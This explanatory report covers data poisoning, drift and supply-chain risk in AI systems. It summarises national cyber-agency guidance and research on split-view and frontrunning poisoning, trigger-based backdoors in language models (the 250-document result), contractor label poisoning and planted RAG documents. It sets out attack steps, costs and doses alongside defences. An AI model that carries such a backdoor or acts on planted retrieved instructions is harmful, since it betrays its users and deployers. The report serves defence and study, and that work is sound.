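# Data poisoning, data drift and supply-chain risk in AI systems, and the defences national cyber agencies recommend

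## What are data poisoning, data drift and supply-chain risk?

Data poisoning is the deliberate modification of data so that an AI system that learns from it or retrieves it behaves as an attacker wants. Data drift is a change over time in the data a deployed system receives, compared with the data it was trained on, and it can happen without an attacker. Supply-chain risk is the risk of compromise through the datasets, models, software, hardware and hosted services that an organisation takes from others to build or run an AI system.

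These risks are more serious for AI than for ordinary software because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers supply examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the outputs fit those examples. It is rarely possible to work out afterwards what rule the model has learned. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), writing with US, New Zealand and UK agencies in the joint AI Data Security sheet, concluded that tampering with the data is a way of tampering with the system's logic.

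A hypothetical insurer runs two AI systems. One is a fraud classifier that scores how likely each incoming claim is to be fraudulent. The insurer retrains it every month on recent claims that staff and an outside contractor have labelled honest or fraudulent. The other is an assistant for claims handlers. It runs on a language model that the insurer downloaded from a public sharing site and answers from a document store of policy wordings, repair-cost guides and correspondence.

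### How data enters a system

The assistant's model was pretrained before the insurer downloaded it. Pretraining is the first training of a model, on a very large general dataset. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No team can vet that much text by hand. Developers scrape the public web or use a dataset that somebody else compiled, which is sometimes only a list of web addresses whose contents each user then downloads. Anyone who controls one of those pages could tamper with a small part of the training data.

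Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. In Vassilev and colleagues' example pipeline, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. People also compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns from those comparisons to score new answers, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. There is far less of this data and its quality is higher, but it may come from many people, any of whom can supply bad data. If the insurer fine-tuned its downloaded model on old correspondence, it would add its own dataset to two that it has never inspected.

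The fraud classifier is trained more simply, on labelled claims, and will be retrained on more of them next month. Claimants therefore write part of its training data, whether they know it or not.

Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a claims handler asks a question, a search component finds relevant passages in the document store and adds them to the model's context, the text it uses to write that answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The insurer can correct a policy wording in the morning and have the assistant use it by noon, without retraining, but a planted document takes effect just as fast. Language models also receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as a command. Some assistants also keep a memory between sessions, which outside content can reach too. In IT Pro's *What is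 memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia warns that an assistant could act on a planted "fact" weeks later, though he adds that security researchers have demonstrated the technique more than attackers have.

### The six lifecycle stages

The agencies' AI Data Security sheet divides the life of an AI system into six stages and assigns risks to each. The middle column of the table below shows what each stage involves for the insurer.

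| Stage | At the insurer | Risks the agencies assign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan and design | Deciding what each system is for and which outside data and models to use | Supply chain |
| 2. Collect and process data | Gathering claims, sending them out for labelling, filling the document store | Supply chain, poisoning |
| 3. Build and use model | Training the classifier, downloading the assistant's model | Supply chain, poisoning |
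| 4. Verify and validate | Testing both systems before release | Supply chain, poisoning |
| 5. Deploy and use | Scoring live claims, answering handlers' questions | Supply chain, poisoning, drift |
| 6. Operate and monitor | Watching accuracy, collecting the next month's claims | Supply chain, poisoning, drift |

Drift enters only at stage 5, because until a system is live there is no incoming data to compare with the training data. Poisoning remains a risk in stages 5 and 6 because many systems continue to be trained after they are deployed. The agencies call for verification each time new data or user feedback goes into a model, and for handling that data as securely as the original training set. The insurer's classifier goes from stage 6 back to stage 2 every month, so securing only the first training set would leave the data added in later months unprotected.

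### How the three risks relate

Poisoning and drift happen to data, while a supply chain is a route by which malicious, mistaken or outdated components can enter an AI system. In separate guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), lists the components that vendors may have to source or manage: training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Each can be compromised in a different way. A dataset can contain poisoned records. An attacker can also alter a model's parameters directly, without touching any training data, which is known as model poisoning. A model file or software library can carry ordinary malicious code that runs when it is loaded, and this code can do damage even if all the model's answers remain correct.

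Data poisoning and supply-chain risk only partly overlap. Poisoning can happen without a supplier, as when an employee with access to the claims database changes the labels. A supplier can also deliver bad data unintentionally. The AI Data Security sheet lists, as one cause of drift, a change upstream in the data pipeline, such as a field that switches from miles to kilometres. If the insurer bought mileage records from a vendor that made that switch, the classifier would start misclassifying claims even though nobody had attacked it. A model trained on bad data can also pass its errors on to other models that developers build on it.

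Drift can also make poisoning easier, because the usual remedy is to retrain on fresh data, which outsiders can influence. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in systems that detect attacks on industrial plant. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because normal sensor readings shift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so the detector learns to treat them as normal and later misses the real attack. The insurer's monthly retraining on claims has the same weakness.

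Hashes and digital signatures appear repeatedly in official advice on these routes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a file so others can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Both tie a file to its source, but they don't show what happened to the contents before publication.

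### Stating a threat precisely

Security engineers write a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, controls and knows, because a general worry that somebody might poison the data is too vague to defend against.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims by the property under attack. An attacker may want to make a system unusable (availability), make it produce the outputs the attacker prefers (integrity), or obtain confidential information (privacy). For generative systems they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. Attackers may control the training examples, their labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs to a finished system, or the documents that a system retrieves. Some can only send queries. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. They have full knowledge in a "white-box"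 attack and little or none in a "black-box" attack, and "grey-box" covers everything between. Researchers use white-box assumptions to test defences against the worst case, though these assumptions are often unrealistic.

Suppose a garage owner wants the classifier to pass inflated invoices for one kind of repair. She controls the invoices she submits each month, but the insurer's reviewers assign the labels. She knows roughly how often the classifier is retrained and which of her claims get paid, but nothing about the model. Spending money on better reviewers would help, as would limiting how many records from one garage can enter a month's training set. Keeping the model's design secret would achieve very little, because her plan doesn't depend on knowing it.

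The table below describes five other threats to the same insurer in the same terms. A backdoor, a term used in one row, is planted behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger.

| Actor | Wants, for example | Controls | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | The assistant to repeat a false claim about a repair product | The text of its own pages, which a crawler or the document store may copy | Little about any model; perhaps when crawlers visit |
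| Labelling contractor | Claims from a friendly garage to pass as honest | Labels on the claims it handles, but not the claims themselves | The labelling rules and part of the training data |
| Insider | To hide a fraud, or to do damage | Possibly records, labels, documents and training code | Possibly everything (white-box) |
| Someone who uploads a model | A backdoor in other people's systems, or code running on their machines | The parameters and every file in the package, until the moment of download | The model completely; who will use it, and for what, hardly at all |
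| Compromised supplier (whoever has broken into it) | Access to the supplier's customers | Whatever the supplier ships: a data feed, a software library, an update | What the supplier knows about its customers |

Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the labels can simply add mislabelled examples, and the model will learn the wrong answer. That is why most research on poisoning aimed at particular inputs assumes the harder "clean-label" case, in which the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. The garage owner is in that position, as is a malware author who submits files to a threat-intelligence service that labels them with antivirus software. The labelling contractor can carry out the easier attack, so a company that checks incoming claims closely but takes the labels on trust is still exposed to the more dangerous of the two.

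The person who uploads a model never touches the insurer's data, so checking the claims database would not reveal the problem. The ASD supply-chain guidance cites 2025 research showing that people continued to upload model files with malicious content to popular sharing platforms without the platforms' security checks flagging them. It also records a 2024 compromise of a published AI library, after which users who installed the package also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. This could have happened without any ill intent from the library's maintainers, which is why the supplier's row describes an intruder's aims rather than the supplier's.

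### Poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks

The three families of attack on predictive systems such as the fraud classifier differ mainly in timing and purpose. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning happens during training and changes the model. It may degrade the model's overall performance, target a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor.

Evasion happens after deployment and doesn't change the model. The attacker alters an input so that a sound model misclassifies it. For example, the garage owner might crop or blur a photograph of a dented door until the classifier passes the claim. Crude methods are enough in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector and found that 100 of the 4,600 samples it had marked as uncertain were evasion attempts. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any sophisticated optimisation.

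Privacy attacks also target a finished model, but aim to extract information from it. Membership inference, a common kind, tests whether a given record was in the training set. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually good fit suggests that the record was used in training. Against the insurer, this attack might reveal that a named person had once made a claim. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training data or recover details of the model.

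These categories of attack overlap somewhat. A backdoor requires an association planted during training and an input containing the trigger after deployment, so the attacker usually has to act at both stages. Poisoning can also aid a privacy attack. Some researchers have planted records in a training set to make it easier to infer properties of the other records.

Generative systems fit the scheme less neatly. NIST updated and restructured that part of the taxonomy for the 2025 edition, although the AI Data Security sheet, published two months later, still cites the 2023 one. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify both data poisoning and model poisoning as supply-chain attacks, which is sensible because different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the product. They classify planting documents in a RAG system's store as indirect prompt injection,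 because the attacker uses material that the system takes in at run time rather than its training. The distinction affects how the insurer can repair the damage. Deleting a bad document from the store removes it from future answers, but deleting a bad record from the training set does not change a classifier that has already learned from it. Both cases count as data poisoning in the broad sense, which includes data that a system retrieves.

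The taxonomy has no entry for drift because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks, not failures that arise without an adversary. The ASD supply-chain guidance matches its risks to NIST's attack categories, but its entry for low-quality or biased data is "None (not an intentional attack)". An insurer that based its risk register on the attack taxonomy alone would therefore omit drift, such as a change in the pattern of honest claims.

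## How does bad data get into a training set?

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker already controlled part of the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could gain that control over real datasets that developers use. They found two ways, both of which exploit the delay between one person viewing the data and another viewing it.

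Publishers distribute large datasets in two forms. Some publish only an index, a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and every user downloads the images separately. LAION-5B, a public index of five billion captioned images, is distributed this way because the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are other common reasons for publishing only an index. Other publishers, including Wikipedia, periodically copy all their content and give everyone the same copy, called a snapshot. Split-view poisoning targets an index, and frontrunning poisoning targets a snapshot.

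### Split-view poisoning

Suppose the insurer wants a model that recognises car damage in photographs, and starts from a public index of captioned images. Two years ago, the curator's software found a picture of a dented door at a web address and recorded the address with the picture's caption. Today the insurer's software visits the same address and downloads whatever is there. The index entry is unchanged, but the content at the address may have changed since it was recorded.

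If a website owner stops paying to renew a domain name, anyone can register it and control what later users download from it. The dataset's curator and its users then see different content at the same address, which is why Carlini and colleagues called the attack split-view poisoning. The captions are stored in the dataset's index, so the attacker can change the images but not their captions.

Even a new dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning. COYO-700M, an index of 747 million images, was released on 30 August 2022. That same day, Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have spent $1,000 to buy lapsed domains that held 0.1% of its images. The curators had spent nearly a year collecting the links, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

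This attack reaches only people who download the data after the domain changes owner, so the researchers also measured how often that happened. They bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To look for earlier attacks, they searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match was a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

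### What $60 and $1,000 would have bought

The prices in the AI Data Security sheet come from this research. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies estimate that effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some, with COYO-700M as the example. Both sums buy a very small share of a dataset. According to Carlini and colleagues, $60 a year at 2023 prices would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) or of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images). They compared datasets using a common budget of $1,000. The table gives their results for six datasets, with the last column calculated from the share and the size.

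| Dataset (year) | Images in the index | Share on expired domains | Share $1,000 would buy, at least | Roughly how many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
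| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for $1,000, but its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%.

Poisoning such a small share of a dataset can still work, at least against one kind of model. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing some images from domains that could have been bought for no more than $1,000 in total. For each picture they targeted, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target pictures. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model wrongly flagged about nine in ten harmless pictures as explicit.

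An experiment therefore supports the $1,000 figure, while the $60 figure relies on earlier findings that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset is often enough. Sixty dollars would buy far more than 1,000 images, but the buyer cannot change the captions, and the cheapest images may not have useful captions.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly. But model developers normally train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, because it forbids them to scrape the live site. If a page contains a malicious edit when it is copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even if editors remove it from Wikipedia minutes later. The snapshots happen at known times, so an attacker can make the edit shortly beforehand. Editors then catch the edit only after the page has been copied, whereas in split-view poisoning the review happens before the attacker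 changes the content.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. They made the estimate without editing any articles, by combining how accurately an outsider could predict when articles would be copied with how long bad edits had survived in 18 months of public edit history. About 32% of reversals of bad edits had taken more than an hour.

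"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calls its estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia conservative, because it resolves uncertainty about timing against the attacker. But it also assumes that Wikipedia would do nothing to stop someone editing every article, and it concedes that rate limits and blocked addresses would probably prevent anyone from reaching 6.5%. The agencies repeat the number without that condition. The number is easier to interpret as a success rate, meaning that about one in fifteen well-timed edits would have reached the snapshot. An attacker interested in only a few articles would be much less likely to run into the limits.

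Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 had a higher rate than English. The median rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) converts the English estimate, 6.5% of Wikipedia, into about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of text for pretraining language models. That figure looks too high. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks at 4.3 billion of the collection's 3,059 billion tokens, or 0.14%. On that basis, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.009% of Dolma, roughly a thirtieth of the 2025 paper's figure.

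Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, which could account for part of the gap, but they would have to give it about thirty times its natural weight to reach 0.27%. The conversion also treats a share of articles as a share of tokens, which works only if the poisoned articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all their text.

The correction matters less than it might seem. Dolma has 6.2 million documents from the two sites, and 6.5% of them is about 400,000. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor.

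### Pages crawled from the open web

A general web crawl is harder to protect than an index or Wikipedia. Users of an index can compare each file with the one the curator saw, and Wikipedia's editors eventually notice most bad edits. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has no such editors and no approved original of each page to check later versions against. Legitimate pages also change all the time, sometimes completely, so even a full rewrite isn't suspicious in itself.

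Crawled pages make up most of the text in some collections. In Dolma, 2,479 billion of the 3,059 billion tokens came from Common Crawl. Soldaini and colleagues first selected English pages and removed repeated paragraphs, which cut the crawl by 84.2%, and then used further rules to remove badly formed or offensive text. A fluent page with one false claim could pass all of these filters.

The agencies recommend that developers look for agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. Carlini and colleagues had suggested this as a possible direction but had not tested it. They warned that it raises the same problem blockchains face, where participants must reach agreement although some may be dishonest.

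Agreement between sites is good evidence only if the sites are independent. Two hundred sites that copy one press release would count as two hundred confirmations, and someone who can buy domains cheaply can create some of the agreement. The rule would also discard true information that only one site publishes, such as a specialist's guide to an unusual repair. It also conflicts with deduplication, because a developer who removes repeated text first has no repeats left to count.

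The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. The insurer could follow that advice for its own classifier, but not for the language model it downloaded, because the model's developer has already decided whether to use crawled data.

### Contractors, users, insiders and other models

Contractors often write or label the examples for fine-tuning. An attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this has been studied less well than that of poisoning public web pages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, consider it the less practical of the two attacks, because companies often check fine-tuning datasets by hand, but also the more powerful. A contractor may control both the text and the label, and the dataset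 is small. In one experiment that Souly and colleagues cite, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat arbitrary words as negative.

The insurer could send the same sample of claims to two labelling firms and investigate where they disagree. This applies cross-site agreement to people, but the insurer would have to pay a second set of fees. The agencies recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. A signature would help the insurer trace a bad batch of labels to its source, but only after someone noticed that the labels were bad.

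User feedback is easier to contribute, since a contributor may need only an account. Souly and colleagues report that researchers have planted a backdoor in a language model by poisoning the human preferences used to train it. Feedback is also difficult to verify, because a user's preference for one answer over another is an opinion, whereas an investigator can establish that a claim was mislabelled. A developer can cap how much each account contributes, but an attacker may have several accounts.

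Insiders can change data after it has passed every check made when it was first accepted. The agencies therefore advise organisations to keep training data, where feasible, in a signed database that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone overwrite old ones. They also advise organisations to verify the database before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

The defences that Carlini and colleagues propose all assume that the dataset's maintainers are honest. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could defeat them by publishing a false index with matching hashes. As a longer-term remedy, they suggest a public log of dataset entries, which would prevent a maintainer from secretly giving different users different versions.

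Developers also train models on data generated by other models, so one model's errors can pass to the next. Image captions are a current example. *Theia* (2026) describes automatic captioning for Incidents1M, a large labelled image collection, and *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) examines datasets with rewritten captions.

Automatic captioning could, in principle, weaken a split-view attack that relies on pairing the wrong image with an old caption, because the new caption would describe the image actually downloaded. But any fault in the captioning model could then spread through the whole dataset. The audit framework has a second model answer questions about each image without using the caption. This can expose captions that describe things not in the image, provided the second model doesn't share the first one's faults.

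### What the fixes cost

Curators can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each file as they first saw it. The user's software computes the hash again after downloading and discards any file that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues describe this as perfect protection against the attack, but the check also discards harmless files. They tested it on CC-3M, for which they had the original 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched. The other 1.8 million had changed, and a website only has to resize or re-encode a picture to change its hash.

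A hash that ignores small visual changes would keep more of the data, but a capable attacker can craft a harmful image that still matches. The agencies tell users to discard every file that fails the check, and don't mention how much data they may lose. They also ask curators to periodically download the files at their own links and remove or flag any that have changed.

This loss of data helps explain why such a well-known protection was missing. When Carlini and colleagues submitted their paper to a security conference, the reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are absent. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. They said the maintainers of LAION-400M made hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

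Frontrunning needs a different remedy, because a hash of a poisoned snapshot would still match. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, the snapshot would capture only about a tenth of malicious edits that lasted 2.5 hours each. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edits.

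Wikipedia could also hold a snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, cutting the number that get through by a factor of five. The public could keep editing the live site during this time, although the agencies describe the measure as a freeze on edits. The snapshot would be slightly older, and Wikipedia would depend more on trusted editors. Both measures give less protection to articles that few people watch, and do little against subtle edits that look valid to a person.

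Carlini and colleagues last reported on adoption in the 2024 version of their paper, when it was partial. They had contacted every maintainer, and six datasets now came with hashes: the two Conceptual Captions sets (CC-3M and Conceptual 12M) and four from LAION. They had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their server. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem, though the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

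Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them.

It is unclear how many maintainers have adopted the fixes since 2024. The agencies were still urging them to do so in May 2025, and developers were still building datasets from links in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* records a download of DataComp, another image collection, with img2dataset as of April 2026. Incidents1M is also available only as labels and web addresses, because of copyright and bandwidth. The downloader in *Theia* kept an image only after the whole file had arrived, which screens out broken files and error pages but not a complete image supplied by a domain's new owner.

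## What does poisoned training data do, and how much of it is needed?

Attackers who get records into a training set may have different goals, so security researchers distinguish availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. The insurer's labelling contractor could attempt any of the three on the fraud classifier.

Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general. If the contractor assigned a fifth of its labels at random, the retrained classifier would flag more honest claims and pass more fraudulent ones, no matter who sent them. The insurer would probably notice, because complaints would rise and any sensible test would show lower accuracy.

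Targeted poisoning causes errors only on cases the attacker has chosen. The contractor might label every claim from one friendly garage as honest and label the rest properly. If that garage sends 50 of the 20,000 claims in a month, the classifier could misclassify all 50 and lose only a quarter of a percentage point in overall accuracy. With a language model, the attacker often targets a particular subject. A model that has learned a falsehood about one repair product will repeat it to anyone who asks about that product.

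Backdoor poisoning makes a model err when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the contractor's accomplices submit some fraudulent claims with an odd product code in the notes, and the contractor labels these claims honest. The classifier learns to associate the code with honest claims, and may pass any later claim that contains it. The attackers don't have to decide in advance which garage or customer will benefit, and they can sell the code to other people.

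### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Before releasing a new version of the classifier, the insurer tests it on claims held back from training. If none of those claims contains the code, a backdoored classifier can score exactly as well as a clean one, because the test never triggers the backdoor. If the insurer instead picks its test claims at random from the batch the contractor labelled, a few may contain both the code and the false label, and the test will count the planted error as a correct answer.

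Guessing at the trigger often fails to reveal a backdoor, even when the guess is close. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger on one of their backdoored language models, it behaved normally 93% of the time.

The same researchers ran eight standard benchmarks on a backdoored version of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Four scores were higher than the clean model's, three were lower and one was the same. The largest difference was one percentage point.

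Targeted poisoning can be hard to detect from benchmark scores. In *PoisonForge* (2026), researchers trained language models to work a chosen name into their answers on a chosen task. Across three benchmarks, the 12 poisoned models' scores differed from those of the original models by an average of 1.0 percentage point and by no more than 3.4.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. A model they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison fell further, to 50%. The fine-tuning itself caused the drop, and the researchers suspect that the poisoned set caused a smaller one because its examples were more varied. Anyone choosing between the two models on this test would have picked the one with the backdoor, though each score rests on only 100 questions.

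### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models are relatively safe, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attacks do need a fixed percentage.

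The researchers pretrained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

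Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only once a model has learned to refuse them.

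They measured gibberish by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing between at each step. Random text has higher perplexity than sensible text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in each model, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

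The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack worked equally well on both. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data, an attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length.

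The figure of 250 is specific to this attack. In another set of experiments, the researchers taught copies of Pythia to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used copies that had completed about a quarter, half and nearly all of their training, to test whether the amount of clean text a model had already seen mattered. It made no difference, and in each case the backdoor was strong after four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before its parameters change. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four contained about 4,100, many more than 250.

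Poisoned examples also seem to be less effective when they are concentrated. When Souly and colleagues put more of them into each batch, they needed more in total. They guess that a model has to go through a certain number of separate parameter updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. An outsider's documents land at random in a huge dataset, so they are spread across batches without any extra effort.

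### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to what the insurer might do itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests that the model was trained to refuse, and harmful requests containing a trigger, which it was trained to answer. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs that produced the attacker's intended behaviour, depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

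The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate for the switch to German passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

The word "near-constant" in the paper's title allows for a slight dependence on the size of the dataset. The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, where S is the success rate, n the number of examples in the dataset and b the number of poisoned ones:

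S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

As the number of poisoned examples, b, grows, 0.86^b approaches zero and the amount of data, n, matters less. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs only about four more examples for a hundred times as much data. The fit is approximate. The matching formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the attack required in the experiments, and the researchers caution that other formulas could describe the same results.

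The training settings mattered far more than the quantity of clean data. One such setting, the learning rate, controls how far each batch of data moves a model's parameters. With a training set of 1,000 examples, the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo required 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

If the insurer fine-tuned its assistant on 100,000 old letters, a rule that allowed up to 0.1% of the records to be suspicious would let through as many as 100, which could be enough to poison the model. Any cap on how much one source contributes should therefore be a fixed number of records, because a percentage cap grows with the dataset, while the number of poisoned records an attacker needs hardly grows.

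### What the 250-document result leaves open

Gibberish and an unwanted change of language are nuisances, and both are much simpler to learn than searching a customer's files for passwords and sending them somewhere. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, accepts that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible, but not that it proves 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, partly because the largest model tested was much smaller.

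Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The backdoor that made Pythia switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 clean training steps. Every version started this clean training at close to 100% success, but how fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean examples afterwards brought success close to zero. Other backdoors and other kinds of poisoning may last longer. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of targeted poisoning in models that reason step by step, further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the success rate only from 81% to 80%.

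A commercial developer would put a pretrained model through post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, but they ran a small imitation of it by training models to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoors' success rate to almost zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples were enough to cut it to below 30%. The imitation favoured the defender because its examples corrected the behaviour that the poison had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

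The 250 documents in the experiments were already in the training set, but a document posted online may not reach one, because crawlers miss pages and filters remove text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much planted web content, such as posts in public discussion sections, ends up in training data.

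### Percentage or count?

Two other studies state the dose as a percentage. All three teams asked different questions, although the percentages seem at first to conflict with the 250-document result. Zhang and colleagues published their study in October 2024, a year before that result. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) published *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tested AI agents, meaning models that carry out commands on a computer as well as write text.

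| Study | Question | Main dose | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Does poison from pretraining survive the training that makes a chatbot? | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | After post-training | Yes, for three of four behaviours |
| Souly and colleagues | Does more clean data mean the attacker needs more poison? | 100 to 500 documents | During and after pretraining | No, for simple behaviours |
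| Hu and colleagues | Can poison from pretraining make a finished agent run an attacker's command? | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | After each training stage | Yes, at that dose |

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them into chatbots with clean data. They planted four behaviours separately. Three used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its context, or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to another, or get a particular fact wrong, whenever anyone asked.

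The attack that produced gibberish survived best, working on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. The attacks that leaked private instructions and planted preferences also survived. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive in any way the safety tests could measure. The trigger still changed those models' answers, but often into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect their models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

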